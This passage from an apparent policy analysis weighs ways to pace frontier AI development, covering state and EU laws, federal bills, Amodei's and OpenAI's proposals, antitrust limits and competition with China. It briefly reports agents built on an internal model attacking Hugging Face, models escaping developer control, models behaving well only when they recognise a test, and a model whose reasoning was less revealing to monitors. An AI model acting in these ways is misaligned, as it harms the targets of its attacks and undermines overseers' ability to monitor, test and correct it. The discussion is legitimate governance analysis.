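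The accord has not visibly slowed releases, which fits Gan's finding that it would leave the race intact. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Nothing in the accord prevented these releases.

### State and European laws

Laws already require frontier developers to assess and disclose some risks. The duties in the final version of New York's RAISE Act closely resemble those in California's SB 53.

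| Law | Main duties around a release | Applies from | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
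| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it against theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall it |

California and New York mostly rely on requiring companies to publish information themselves. California also requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and share some internal assessments confidentially, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor's amendments removed the ban and lowered the fines.

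These fines are small compared with the value of a launch. If an early release earns a company $20 billion, as in the earlier example, it would take 20,000 violations at California's maximum to cancel the gain. The European fine is larger, at 3 per cent of sales, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If a company were certain to pay that much, its break-even probability would fall from 1.7 to 1.5 per cent. A company that meets every duty pays no fine, however dangerous its model turns out to be.

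A disclosure law can expose careless companies, but they may comply only on paper. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He suspects that xAI or Meta could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

European law has a different gap. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before a model goes on sale. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an internal research model.

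California's legislators have also considered how to create a market for outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Certification could encourage more testing, but the legal protection would weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. Auditors might also compete for customers by being lenient.

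### Federal bills and the burden of proof

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would create a market of assessors licensed by the Department of Commerce. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, these developers would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptable, including during internal use. The government could also impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government officials, rather than licensed assessors, to review the most advanced models.

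Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but it would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

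This power could stop a release, but the government has the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and a judge would have had no better evidence than OpenAI did. Failing to rule it out might not be enough to show that a billion-dollar loss was foreseeable. The bill is therefore better suited to a model that has already escaped or begun an attack than to a launch whose danger nobody can quantify.

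### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei asked for much more in the essay he published on 30 November. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, describes most of his five principles in detail.

Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Outsiders would then have information about training and internal use, which the EU law mostly leaves out.

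Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. They could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

He would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. If that became law, a company could no longer remove them for publishing an embarrassing report.

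The fourth principle is a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker reports that safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait.

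Finally, an agency could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Amodei previously also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows the company down.

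Parekh thinks the testing and threshold proposals together amount to something close to a licence to train, since the agency could act even without an imminent danger. A company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to wait, which would reverse the burden of proof in Anthropic's earlier bill. This approach would need an agency able to judge the safeguards, and thezvi asks what would give the required tests "teeth".

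Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, but Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, and Trump has warned against strict rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* covers critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

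### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Research does not stop during the wait, since the company can keep using its older models. The time lost is roughly

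W × (1 − old speed / new speed)

where W is the length of the wait, and the speeds are how fast research goes with the older and the newer model. Suppose the older model lets the company work at twice the speed it could reach without AI.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times normal | 3 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
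| 10 times normal | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

A company loses little by waiting to release a model that is only slightly better, and much more when the model is a big leap. This is useful because a sudden leap is what people fear most from self-improvement. The agency can also enforce a date without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check such claims. The wait also does little good if nobody learns anything from it. Fourteen days may be enough to repeat standard tests, but probably not to discover that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

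The rule covers a company's internal use of a model for research, so it wouldn't by itself stop the company from selling the model on the first day.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals a few hours after Amodei did, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much more intelligent AI can be than people, which society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds.

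OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with an international authority to inspect the strongest systems. The new proposal has more detail about measurement but leaves out the authority.

OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The formula is

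perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each one before seeing it. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A single number would make a common limit easier to write down. But perplexity depends on the test passage and on how a model divides text into fragments, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this problem and also that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold. The figures OpenAI has published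 also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model. This seems a good choice, because OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's. But their post does not say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. A limit that nobody outside the companies can check would still leave each company unsure of its rivals' standards.

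### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

An agreement among AI companies to delay releases might prevent a catastrophe, but it would look much like a cartel. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that none of them would release a stronger model before July, their customers would have to wait for a better product, and the companies could keep charging for the old one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, judges apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm warns that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement in the first group. A company that loses in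 court can owe its victims three times their losses, and the government can bring criminal charges.

Courts may give a safety argument little weight. In an earlier case, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

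Companies face less antitrust risk if they invest in safety research together but each decide their own timetable, according to Holland & Knight. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research, but a joint delay is not joint research. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. European competition law raises similar questions, though Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful if they do not keep new companies out.

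A waiver could do harm, because rivals who met to discuss safety would learn one another's launch plans, which could help them keep prices high. Congress could limit the waiver to particular safety measures and require officials to attend their meetings. It could instead set the pace by law, so that companies would not need an agreement with one another.

Published reports could also help without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company may slow down if it can see its rival slowing down, and evaluators such as METR can make that visible. But METR's November report showed that Anthropic had sped up, which could just as easily encourage rivals to hurry.

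### Foreign rivals

If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese companies could catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News. In the earlier example, a developer that waited 90 days after a large leap would lose 72 days of progress, or 20 to 40 per cent of such a lead. Waiting after each of several leaps in a row could use up all of it.

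Amodei proposes slowing China as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres and stop them from copying American models. These measures would help Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to examine them carefully but does not make them wrong.

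*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and they could steal American algorithms or weights. If American models were less advanced, they would have less to copy. The argument is convincing while Chinese companies depend heavily on imitation, but it weakens as they make more discoveries of their own.

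### Incumbents and lost benefits

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (quoted by Freedom Bunker). The federal bills reduce the risk of shutting out newcomers by applying their strictest duties only to very large companies. A start-up would gain if only its bigger rivals had to wait 90 days.

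The bigger problem for newcomers could be a shortage of assessors. Amuseonx compares it to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months to get. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditing office would check every year whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent. More assessors would shorten the wait, but companies could then look for the most lenient one, which is a reason to let the government assign assessors to companies.

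Slower progress also delays medical discoveries and other benefits. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, especially if the government does it badly. They would first define when automated AI research poses severe risks. They would encourage a company to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading existing AI more widely, only after it passed that point. This would protect many of the benefits, because customers could keep using the models already on sale.

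Their approach depends on recognising the threshold in time, which METR and Anthropic found hard even with months of internal data. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will resort to a flawed version later if nobody works out the mechanisms now.
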